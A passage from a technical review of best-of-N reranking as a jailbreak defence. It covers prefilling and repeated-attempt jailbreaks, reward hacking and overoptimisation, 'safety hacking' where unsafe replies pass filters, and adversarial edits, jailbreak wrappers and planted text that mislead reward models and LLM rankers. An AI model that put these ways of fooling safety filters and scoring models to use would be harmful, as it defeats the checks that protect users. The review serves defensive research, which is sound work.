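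On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with the calculated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the generator unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the generator with separate models of helpfulness and harm, did better. ARGS and PARGS, which steer the generator one token at a time, did badly on helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to how they score unfinished replies; ARGS, for example, uses a reward model trained only on complete replies. The same problem and the computation needed for scoring may also have contributed to the poor results of the tree searches in Qiu and colleagues' test.

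### When the grader resembles the reranker

In most of these experiments, another model classifies replies as harmful or harmless. As in Anthropic's experiment, this makes reranking look more effective than it is if the classifier and the reranker make the same mistakes.

Suppose all eight candidates for a prompt are harmful, and a classifier mistakes each one for safe 10 per cent of the time, independently. If the system returns a candidate at random, the classifier will count it as harmful 90 per cent of the time. But if the same classifier both picks the safest-looking candidate and grades it, it will count the result as harmful only when it classifies all eight as harmful. The probability of that is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. With 32 candidates it falls to 3 per cent, although every reply is still harmful. A separate grader with the same error rate, but whose errors were unrelated to the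 classifier's, would still count 90 per cent as harmful. Selecting an output because it exploits the errors of an imperfect scoring model is called reward hacking.

Qiu and colleagues do not name the model that graded attack success in their experiments, which makes their results harder to interpret. If it was Llama Guard 3 1B, the classifier they used as the reranker, best-of-32 failed only when that classifier classed all 32 candidates as unsafe, and the true attack success rate could be higher than 58 per cent. If it was a different model, some failures could have occurred because Llama Guard ranked an unsafe candidate above a safe one.

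Lin and Zhang's results are easier to trust because they ranked replies with a general reward model and graded them with a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3. In two of their three tests, both models belong to the Llama family, so they may make some of the same mistakes. But the reward model didn't choose replies for their Llama Guard scores, so the inflation should be much smaller than in the example above.

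Chittepu and colleagues first graded their replies with two public models of helpfulness and harm from PKU-Alignment, the group whose code they had used to train their own reward and cost models. Changing λ clearly affected both scores. But when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the same qualities from 1 to 10, its ratings for best-of-N hardly changed, whether λ was zero, the calculated value or higher.

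They argue that GPT-4o-mini was the less suitable grader because it tended to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other pair of models. This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if much of the improvement appeared only when models similar to the rerankers graded the replies. Human ratings of the replies could help show which explanation is right.

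Adding graders that had no part in building the system is a simple precaution. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a model trained to draft an answer and check it before replying, with rewards from Llama Guard 3 8B. The paper therefore also reports results from two other graders, and the model did best on both.

In the same tests, applying Llama Guard to the untrained model's finished replies raised the share of attacks that failed from 65 to 87 per cent, according to a HarmBench classifier that wasn't used in the filtering. This doesn't show that filtering is better than reranking, because the attacks and generator differ from those in the best-of-N tests. But a filter can block a harmful reply even when the generator produces no safe one, and a lack of safe candidates was apparently a common problem for best-of-N.

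### How much carries over to leading assistants

The prefilling attack targets the generator's safety training and is not designed to get past the reranker. In their tests, Qiu and colleagues and Lin and Zhang used the same prefilled openings with and without reranking, and did not revise them after seeing which replies got through. An adaptive attacker could search for an opening that makes harmful replies score well with the reranker.

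These tests also did not measure the effect of repeated attempts. Lin and Zhang's 34.3 per cent is an average over four runs, but an attacker who could send each request four times would need only one success. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* describes an attack that tries many variations of a request, where N is the number of attempts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this attack succeeded on 91 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B after 1,200 variations of each and on 98 per cent after 3,600. Against a version of the model with additional safety training, it succeeded on 14 per cent after 7,200. Neither group tested a reranker against repeated attempts.

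The results also have limited relevance because the attacker must fix the opening of the reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Someone with their own copy of an open model can do this, but they can also run it without a reranker, and Qiu and colleagues accept that their defence works only for closed models. The results therefore apply most directly to a company that runs the model itself and lets outside software supply the first words of a reply. Other jailbreaks, such as role-play, leave the opening free, so the candidates may differ more and give a reranker a wider choice.

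The best-of-N and search experiments used generators with at most 8 billion parameters, from Alpaca-7B (2023) to Qwen3-8B (2025), and none is close to the leading models of 2026. A better-trained generator should produce safe candidates more often, and Qwen3-8B, the newest, had the lowest attack success rate in these tests. But it was already the hardest to attack without reranking, and best-of-64 removed a little under half of the successful attacks. A more capable generator may also write harmful replies that are harder to detect with a small classifier.

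## Can drawing more candidates make the output less safe?

Drawing more candidates can make the output less safe if the reranker overrates some of the unsafe ones. Each extra candidate adds a chance of finding a safe reply, but also of finding an unsafe one that scores above all the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, had two reward models choose among the same 256 replies to each of 714 harmful requests. Compared with returning a single reply, choosing among 256 made the output less safe with one reward model and safer with the other.

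### How selection favours errors

A reward model's score reflects a candidate's true quality plus some error. The candidate with the highest score is therefore likely to be one whose error happens to be in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of this effect for a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the errors average zero, a candidate's expected quality is

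average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. If the two are equal, only half of a candidate's apparent advantage is real. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the best of 8 candidates scores about 2.0 points above average but is only 1.0 better, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 points above average but is only 2.3 better.

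More candidates still help in this case, although the score overstates the improvement. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among the highest-scoring replies. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on replies where the longer ones were always better. It learns to reward length, and continues to do so even when replies are so long that extra length no longer improves them. The more candidates a system draws, the more likely it is to find replies unlike those the reward model was trained on.

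### The first careful measurement

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen accuracy fall when they drew more than about 400 solutions per problem. Gao and colleagues looked for a formula for this decline, which they call overoptimisation. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies to ordinary instructions, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then used a small model to choose among N candidates and the large one to grade the choice.

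Their formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the replies that the system returns have moved from the generator's usual output. For best-of-N it is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. With d = √K, the average gain in true quality over a single reply is

gain = d(α − βd)

The parameter α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25.

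| Candidates | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because d grows slowly. In this case, the system would have to draw about 24 million candidates to lose the whole gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and its prediction held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before quality fell. A generator five times as large gained less from reranking, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

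The experiment has two main limits as evidence about safety. The judge was a model, so the results don't cover cases where human raters prefer a reply that only looks good. The prompts were ordinary instructions and the curve averages over them, so quality on some prompts may peak much earlier than the average suggests.

### How the reward model's training data matters

Gao and colleagues found that more training data raised quality and reduced overoptimisation, but they had no clear formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the choice of a reply as picking from a set of values that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, using only the results of M pairwise comparisons. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

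σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that would be relevant to a given prompt. It represents how much the comparisons made for other prompts reveal about this one.

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Drawing more candidates raises K, but once K exceeds the second term, the comparisons contain too little information to support further selection. K grows roughly as log N, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to pM. On this reasoning, a jailbreak unlike the reward model's training data would have a low p, so the maximum number of candidates the system could safely draw would be far lower than for everyday prompts.

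Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. With error-free comparisons, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gain that each reward model achieved. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well, so it is more certain that the gain grows slowly than that it follows √(log M) exactly. If p were 1, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the upper limit by only 37 per cent. The judge was again a model, and it graded general quality, not safety.

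### Safety hacking

Developers can remove unsafe candidates before ranking the rest, but the system may still return one that the filter misses. In the bathroom example, the filter catches D, the dangerous reply with the highest quality score. If it had missed D, the system would have returned it. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for returning an unsafe candidate that passes the learned filter.

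An unsafe output can have two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe candidates among those the filter admits. Amplification is how much the ranking raises the chance that one of these unsafe candidates is returned. A filter with few errors keeps contamination low but does not control amplification.

Take one prompt with N independent candidates. Let s(t) be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u(t) be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. For any threshold t, the probability of safety hacking is at least

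(1 − s(t))^N − (1 − s(t) − u(t))^N

This is the probability that no admitted safe candidate scores above t while at least one admitted unsafe candidate does. The system then has to return an unsafe reply. The probability of safety hacking is also at most

1 − (1 − u(t))^N + (1 − u(t) − s(t))^N

because the system certainly avoids it when at least one admitted safe candidate scores above t and no admitted unsafe candidate does. The two bounds may use different thresholds, and the best choice makes them as tight as possible.

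Suppose that 1 per cent of candidates are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe candidate can. The system then returns an unsafe reply whenever it draws at least one of them, which happens at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 candidates and 99 per cent with 500.

Usually some safe candidates can reach any given score, so the general condition for certain failure lets the threshold rise with N. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there are thresholds t_N for which

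N·s(t_N) → 0 and N·u(t_N) → ∞

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe admitted candidates that score above the threshold. At high enough scores, the safe candidates disappear while the unsafe ones become more and more numerous.

Drawing more candidates can make the output less safe even when the filter and reward model are accurate on average. In one of the paper's examples, the generator has only two possible replies, and the unsafe one has probability ε. The filter wrongly admits it, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. For ε = 0.001, both models are correct on 99.9 per cent of the generator's output, but with 3,000 candidates, best-of-N returns the unsafe reply 95 per cent of the time. A developer who tested both models on typical replies would have little reason to expect this.

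### A toy case

Wachi and colleagues simulated a system whose filter correctly rejects 60 per cent of candidates. The filter admits the rest, which are safe candidates (39 per cent of the total) and unsafe ones (1 per cent). Among those admitted, safe candidates have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones. It therefore scores unsafe candidates lower on average, but its errors on them are typically five times as large.

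With one candidate, the ranking has no effect, so the failure rate should be close to the share of admitted candidates that are unsafe, which is one in 40. In the simulation, the rate was 2.3 per cent among the trials in which the system returned a reply. With 8,192 candidates, it was 99.96 per cent. There are then about 3,195 safe and 82 unsafe candidates to rank. The best safe one typically scores about 1.5, and each unsafe one has a chance of just under 10 per cent of scoring higher, so at least one of the 82 almost certainly will. The same kind of calculation gives a failure rate of about 14 per cent with 100 candidates and 69 per cent with 1,000.

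In one variation on the simulation, the system picked at random among the admitted candidates, and the failure rate stayed near one in 40 whatever the number of candidates. In another, the errors on unsafe candidates were as small as those on safe ones, and the failure rate fell to zero by 32 candidates. With 8,192 candidates and an error size of 0.6, it was 0.697. A large N is therefore harmful only when the reward model makes large enough errors in favour of unsafe candidates. Wachi and colleagues simply assumed such errors in the toy case.

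### Two reward models, the same candidates

To test whether real reward models behave this way, they drew 256 replies to each of the 714 test prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger version of the classifier that Qiu and colleagues used, kept only the replies it rated at least 95 per cent likely to be safe. A reward model called Beaver ranked those, and a separate HarmBench classifier then labelled the returned replies as safe or unsafe.

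The prompts came from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. Wachi and colleagues call the prompts adversarial but don't describe adding a jailbreak or any other attack, so the results probably concern plain harmful requests. Without reranking, the HarmBench classifier judged more than 90 per cent of the admitted replies safe, which also fits plain requests better than strong jailbreaks.

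As the number of candidates (N) increased from 1 to 256, the rate of unsafe selections rose from 9.1 to 13.4 per cent with Beaver but fell to 6.8 per cent with Skywork-Reward-V2. The table breaks these rates down by how the unsafe reply was chosen. The rates exclude prompts on which the system abstained, and the parts don't always add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

| Reason for the unsafe selection | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
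|---|---|---|---|
| The filter admitted no safe candidate | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Extra candidates reduced the first kind of failure, because the filter nearly always admitted at least one safe reply out of 256. But they also introduced the second kind, which cannot occur with a single candidate. With Beaver, but not with Skywork, the new failures outnumbered the ones prevented.

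The candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels were identical in both tests, so the reversal must come from the ranking. Beaver more often gave its highest scores to unsafe replies, while Skywork more often gave them to safe ones. One possible explanation is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which uses a separate model to score harm, so Beaver may reward a full answer even when the request is harmful. Wachi and colleagues did not test this. Skywork's advantage fits Lin and Zhang's results, in which a Skywork model of the same series and size made a prefilling attack less successful.

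Skywork's ranking favoured safer outputs on average for these requests, with up to 256 candidates. A developer can't conclude from this that Skywork will remain safe with more candidates or on other prompts, and a jailbreak could still reverse the ranking on individual prompts.

How abstentions are counted also affects the comparison. On a separate set of 179 prompts, Llama Guard let through about 83 per cent of candidates. If it did the same on the test prompts, a system with one candidate returned an unsafe reply to about 7.6 per cent of all prompts. A system with 256 candidates seldom abstains, so Skywork's improvement over all prompts would be smaller than the fall from 9.1 to 6.8 per cent, and Beaver's deterioration would probably be larger than it appears.

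Wachi and colleagues also tested Beaver with a different filter, ShieldGemma 2B. The rate of unsafe selections rose from 12.1 to 14.8 per cent, a smaller increase than with Llama Guard. When this filter admitted both safe and unsafe replies to a prompt, an unsafe one scored highest 35 per cent of the time.

All these rates depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes. But the classifier was not used to choose the replies, and grades from a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, support the main result. GPT-5 mini graded replies on both safety and usefulness, and its grades for Beaver's choices got worse as N increased, even as Beaver's scores for them rose.

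### Limiting how strongly the system selects

Amplification happens because best-of-N can return a rare candidate far more often than the generator produces it. Wachi and colleagues limit this with a method they call constrained pessimistic sampling. The system filters the candidates as before and caps extreme scores. It then picks one of the admitted candidates at random, giving each a weight of

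max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where β sets the strength of the limit, and the system chooses λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose three admitted candidates score 1, 2 and 4. Best-of-N always returns the third. With β = 1, λ is 1.5 and the system returns the third five times in six, the second once in six and the first never. With β = 3, it returns them about 52, 30 and 19 per cent of the time.

The guarantee compares this system with one that picks at random among admitted candidates. Let κ be the unsafe share of admitted candidates. For each returned reply, take the ratio between its probability under the system and its probability under random picking, and let C be the average of this ratio. Then the probability of returning an unsafe reply differs from κ by at most

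√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

For constrained pessimistic sampling, C is at most 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the capped scores, however many candidates the system draws. In the toy case, κ is 2.5 per cent, the scores run from 0 to 4 and β is 1, so C is at most 5 and the failure rate can't exceed about 34 per cent. In the simulation, the failure rate stayed between 1.5 and 2.4 per cent. With β = 0.02, which allows much stronger selection, it reached 15 per cent at 8,192 candidates.

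The method can't remove unsafe candidates that the filter has admitted, because their scores are its only information about which ones are unsafe. Even with the strictest limit, C = 1, it picks at random and returns an unsafe reply with probability κ. Only a better filter or a safer generator can lower κ.

With Skywork, the pessimistic method selected unsafe replies more often than best-of-N did, at 8.7 per cent against 6.8 per cent with 256 candidates. Skywork tended to rank safe replies highest, so it was better to always take the top reply. The pessimistic method sometimes chose lower-ranked replies, which lost much of this benefit and kept its rate closer to the 9.1 per cent of a single candidate. With Beaver, the same restraint protected against a bad ranking and kept the rate below that of best-of-N.

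### Is best-of-N the best rule?

The idea of a pessimistic rule comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, who argue that best-of-N is inferior even without a safety filter. They measure how far the average true quality of the returned reply falls short of that of a good target system. The reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the generator's usual output, and C now measures how much more often the target system gives its replies than the generator does. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the shortfall of best-of-N is at most on the order of

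C/N + ε√N

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as the system finds more good replies. The second grows because a small average error can hide a large error on rare replies. If ε is 0.1, for example, the reward model could be perfect on 99 per cent of the generator's output and wrong by a full point on the rest. A hundred candidates will include at least one of those bad cases 63 per cent of the time.

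At the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in some cases. Their method, which uses the same kind of weights as constrained pessimistic sampling but no filter, guarantees a shortfall proportional to ε, the lowest possible for any method. If a developer reduced the reward model's error to an eighth, the guaranteed shortfall would fall to an eighth with their method but only to a quarter with best-of-N. Their method needs somewhat more candidates, but its guarantee does not weaken when the system draws more than it needs. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of their method levelled off.

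Sriraman and Block (2026) reach the opposite conclusion with a different measure in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They argue that developers usually train reward models on pairwise comparisons, so there may be no meaningful true score to average. Doubling every score also changes the squared error but not the candidate that best-of-N returns. They therefore use the win rate, which is the probability that the returned reply is better than a fresh reply from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win.

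Let e be the share of pairs of ordinary replies that the reward model puts in the wrong order. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall in win rate is at most on the order of

N·e + E_N

where E_N is the part of the target system's output that is too rare under the generator for N draws to reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no other method can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall than best-of-N with the right N. The cases that counted against best-of-N in the earlier paper depend on rare replies with very large differences in quality. These can change an average a great deal but have little effect on how often one reply beats another.

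The first term still grows with N, so overoptimisation remains possible. As a remedy, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing N candidates and returning a random one from the top 1/M of the ranking. With M = 10 and 1,000 candidates, the system picks at random from the best 100. Drawing more candidates then doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the system never selects more strongly than one in ten. Sriraman and Block also show that the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse than this rule on win rate.

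If the rule is applied after a safety filter, the chance that it returns an unsafe reply is at most about M times the unsafe share of the candidates the filter admits. In the toy case with M = 10 and many candidates, it would return an unsafe reply about 5 per cent of the time, whereas best-of-N does so almost every time. Like the pessimistic method, it would still return some of the unsafe candidates that the filter admits.

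The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different goals, but the choice of goal matters for safety. Suppose an assistant gives a slightly better reply than usual to 99 prompts out of 100 and dangerous instructions in reply to the last. Its win rate is 99 per cent, and it would be the same if the last reply were only dull. With an average score, the developer can make the dangerous reply count as far worse than a dull one by giving it a low enough value. If replies are judged only as acceptable or unacceptable, the two measures agree, and best-of-N with the right N is close to optimal on both.

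Choosing N, the number of candidates, is harder when someone is attacking the system. The best N depends on the reward model's errors, and Huang and colleagues note that a developer may be unable to tell when more candidates begin to do harm for a particular prompt. An N tuned on ordinary prompts may therefore be far too large for adversarial ones.

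## How robust is the reranker itself?

For a fixed prompt, drawing more candidates gives the system more chances to select an output that the reranker wrongly scores highly. An attacker can also choose a prompt on which the reranker makes more of these mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers edit a prompt or a reply and check whether a scoring model still ranks the better reply first. Small edits often reverse the ranking. Training the scoring model on edited texts makes its rankings harder to reverse, but mainly for the kinds of edit included in the training.

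### Two routes to the reranker

A reward model usually reads the prompt s along with each candidate h, so its score r(h; s) depends on the prompt in two ways. First, the wording of s can change the scores even if the candidates stay the same. Second, the generator writes each candidate in response to s, so the prompt also affects the candidates' length, tone and format. If the reranker overrates some of these features, a prompt that brings them out in harmful candidates will raise those candidates' scores. In the bathroom example, a user who asks for a thorough cleaning routine will probably get more replies like D, which got the highest quality score because of its fluent detail.

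An attacker can manipulate a majority vote over final answers only by the indirect route, but can manipulate a language model acting as a judge by both routes. If the judge compares several candidates at once, wording in one can also change how it judges the others. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in search engines, where language models rank documents. Text planted in a document could make many of the models rank that document first, and larger models were generally easier to manipulate. Models with an encoder-decoder design, in which one component reads the input and another writes the output, were much more resistant, though the ones tested had at most 3 billion parameters.

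In document ranking, the attacker writes the document that the model ranks. An attacker who is using an assistant can't write the candidates, and has to get the generator to produce wording that misleads the reranker. The difference is smaller when the assistant quotes a web page or an email, because a candidate may then contain text that an attacker wrote.

### Hiding the prompt from the reranker

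If the reranker reads only the candidates, an adversarial prompt can't influence it directly, but the reranker also loses the context it needs to judge them. Candidate B in the bathroom example, "Yes, they clean better together", is dangerous because the question was about bleach and vinegar, but it would be harmless if the question were about vinegar and warm water.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case from a classifier that had to detect injuries in story continuations. One character insists that he is fine, another tells him to look at his hand, and he asks what is wrong with it. The continuation is "It's your only one!" The conversation makes the injury clear, but the continuation itself mentions neither a hand nor an injury. The classifier missed the injury even though its input included the earlier lines. A classifier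 given only the continuation would have had almost no evidence of an injury.

A model that scores quality needs the prompt to tell whether a reply answers the question. A safety filter can judge some replies without it, since working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever the user asked. A developer could therefore run the filter twice, once with the prompt and once without, and reject a candidate if either check finds harm. Wording in the prompt that makes the first check too lenient would have no direct effect on the second. The filter would still miss a reply that is harmful only in context if the prompt misleads the first check. Two checks also reject more innocent replies. If each wrongly rejects 2 per cent of them and the two never reject the same one, the system rejects 4 per cent.

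### Changes that should make no difference

The benefit of hiding the prompt depends on how easily prompts sway real scoring models. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a model has to prefer the better of two replies, so guessing would be right half the time. It altered the prompts or replies in 28 ways that should not affect which reply is better. It then tested seven reward models and three language models acting as judges, all among the top models on RewardBench in December 2024.

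Four of the changes placed a harmful request inside a published jailbreak prompt. The two replies, a refusal and a harmful answer, stayed the same, so any change in the ranking came through the direct route. The table shows how often five of the models preferred the refusal.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak 1 | Jailbreak 2 | Jailbreak 3 | Jailbreak 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 3B | 91% | 96% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
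| GRM, 8B | 89% | 55% | 58% | 39% | 55% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 87% | 88% | 32% | 47% | 86% |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B (judge) | 92% | 98% | 89% | 89% | 95% |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B (judge) | 91% | 67% | 8% | 12% | 61% |

With the second jailbreak, the self-taught evaluator preferred the harmful answer 92 per cent of the time. This nearly inverts the ranking, and when a ranking is inverted, drawing more candidates makes the output less safe. People wrote these jailbreaks to manipulate generators, so an attacker could mislead this judge without knowing it exists.

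Neither size nor type explains which models failed. Skywork-Critic is also a 70-billion-parameter judge, and its accuracy barely changed. The smaller GRM model held up, while the larger one did little better than chance. Some models did better with the first jailbreak than without it, perhaps because it made the request look more suspicious. The refusal was always the right choice in this test, so a model that favoured refusals whenever a prompt looked odd would have scored well but been a poor reranker for innocent prompts.

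Other changes affected only the replies, so they show what can go wrong along the indirect route. Adding misleading comments, which don't change what a program does, lowered the accuracy of GRM 3B on pairs of programs from 96 to 10 per cent, and eight of the ten models fell below 50 per cent. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, the right solution always gives its answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model fell from 95 to 73 per cent, apparently because it had learned to recognise the format as well as the mathematics.

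Random typing errors mattered less, changing accuracy by at most 8 points for nine of the ten models when 30 per cent of the words were affected. Paraphrasing the prompt and both replies did more harm, lowering the accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model from 83 to 68 per cent. The model's preference must have flipped on at least 15 per cent of the pairs, and on more if some flips corrected earlier mistakes. However, another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues can't guarantee that each one kept the exact meaning.

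High accuracy on the standard test also did not reliably predict robustness. In 18 of the 28 changes tested, the reward model that was most accurate before the change was no longer the most accurate after it.

### When a search picks the change

reWordBench applied the same changes to every model, but an attacker can look for a change that works on a particular model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested such targeted changes on three kinds of scoring model. These were a retriever (110 million parameters), which finds documents for a search query; a search reranker (600 million), which puts the retrieved documents in order; and a reward model (3 billion), which scores replies. For all three, the criterion is that a text that should lose must not outscore one that should win.

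For the reward model, they used 100 prompts, each with one good and three bad replies, on which every version of the model had ranked the good reply first. An automatic search then edited each bad reply until it outscored the good one or the search had taken 512 steps. The edits were of three kinds:

- small changes to characters and words
- swaps of words or word pieces, chosen with access to the model's parameters
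- replacements with plausible words suggested by another language model.

The searches succeeded on 93, 95 and 99 per cent of the bad replies respectively. Success rates were similar or higher against the retriever and the search reranker. The plausible words leave the text more readable than the other edits, and they needed the fewest steps against the reward model, 49 on average.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a good text and counted any rise in its score as a failure. The score rose in 31 per cent of cases with the retriever and 21 per cent with the search reranker, but only 2 per cent with the reward model.

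These success rates don't predict how often an attack on a whole assistant would work. The search could edit each reply directly and test more than 130,000 versions of it, while an attacker who controls only the prompt has far less influence over the reply. A heavily edited reply may also be nonsense. A quality model that rates nonsense highly has failed, but the reply isn't necessarily dangerous. The high rates do show that nearly every bad reply could be edited into a version that the reward model overrated.

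A test with a weaker search could have hidden this. When Tamber and colleagues used fewer steps and variants in the search, their training method seemed to protect a retriever much better than it did against the full search. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including some with output checks.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Tamber and colleagues compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, the series that made outputs safer in the tests by Lin and Zhang and by Wachi and colleagues. The version with 3 billion parameters generally resisted edits better than those with 1 billion and 8 billion. Inserted sentences raised scores more often in larger models.

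### Training on adversarial examples

The usual remedy is to add the edited texts to the reranker's training. For most kinds of edit, Tamber and colleagues added the penalty

w × max(0, r(edited text) − r(original text))²

where w sets its weight. The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score, and a large rise costs much more than a small one. They trained separate reward models on different kinds of change, and one on a combination. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against each.

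| Training | Character and word edits | Swaps using the model's parameters | Plausible replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Swaps using the model's parameters | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in the numbers that represent words | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
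| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Combined training gave the best overall protection, but nearly two-thirds of the searches using the first two kinds of edit still succeeded. No model was trained on plausible replacements, and that attack still worked at least 96 per cent of the time, although combined training raised the average number of steps it took from 49 to 83.

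Training against one kind of change gave the reward model some protection against the others, but this wasn't true of every scoring model. Training a search reranker on inserted sentences cut its failure rate on them from 21.1 to 0.2 per cent. However, attacks using the first two kinds of edit succeeded slightly more often than before, so a developer who tested only inserted sentences would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

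The reward model became more robust with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Its average score on two preference tests fell from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent after combined training.

The poor result for paraphrases seems to contradict reWordBench, where the same idea worked well. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to minimise

(r(h) − t)² + α(r(h) − r(h′))²

where t is the human rating of reply h, h′ is a paraphrase of it, and α was usually 10. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores. In everyday conversations, the changes in reWordBench lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 15.3 points and that of the new model by only 7.9. The training also helped against changes very unlike paraphrases.

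The two results probably disagree because the tests measure different things, although the models and training data also differed. Wu and colleagues applied a fixed list of changes, and a model can handle most of them while still having many weaknesses that the list doesn't cover. Tamber and colleagues searched until they found such a weakness. Training on paraphrases may therefore defend well against random input errors but poorly against attackers.

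Even on the fixed list, it didn't improve the ranking of safe and unsafe replies. The changes lowered the new model's accuracy on the safety pairs by 5.8 points, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model, but the new model started lower, at 78.9 per cent instead of 84.6. After the changes its accuracy was 73.1 per cent, compared with 75.3 for the ordinary model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. The new model did better as a reranker choosing among 64 candidates for general prompts. A language model acting as judge rated its choices above the ordinary model's, but in at most 59 per cent of comparisons.

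### Finding new mistakes automatically

Developers can train a model to find replies that the reward model overrates, rather than listing kinds of edit in advance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for replies that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. Human judges then compared 50 of these replies per target with ordinary ones. They confirmed that the target had preferred the worse reply in 100 per cent of cases for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 per cent for a 340-billion-parameter one. The weaknesses varied. The largest model, for example, gave unexpectedly high scores to replies without punctuation.

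The researchers then trained smaller reward models of their own. They added about 1,000 of the overrated replies to the training data, each as the worse reply in a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their method no longer found successful examples. Adding many more examples made the results worse, probably because the examples were too similar to one another.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the new reward model by using it to train a generator with reinforcement learning. Over many steps, this training tends to push the generator toward whatever the reward model overrates. With the new reward model, the generator kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Its best quality was only slightly higher in the setting where they could measure it most directly, so the main benefit was to delay the decline in quality. The new reward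 model should also help a best-of-N system, since that also selects for high scores, but they didn't test one.

The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench was almost unchanged, at 84.0 per cent compared with 83.3, and on its safety questions it fell from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent.

This work's own method stopped finding examples, but that is weak evidence that no other method could. Tamber and colleagues point out that the work did not test the new reward models against standard attacks, and their own results suggest that protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another.

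### Using several rerankers

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the ranking. The simplest version takes the average. A more cautious one uses

average score − λ × standard deviation of the scores

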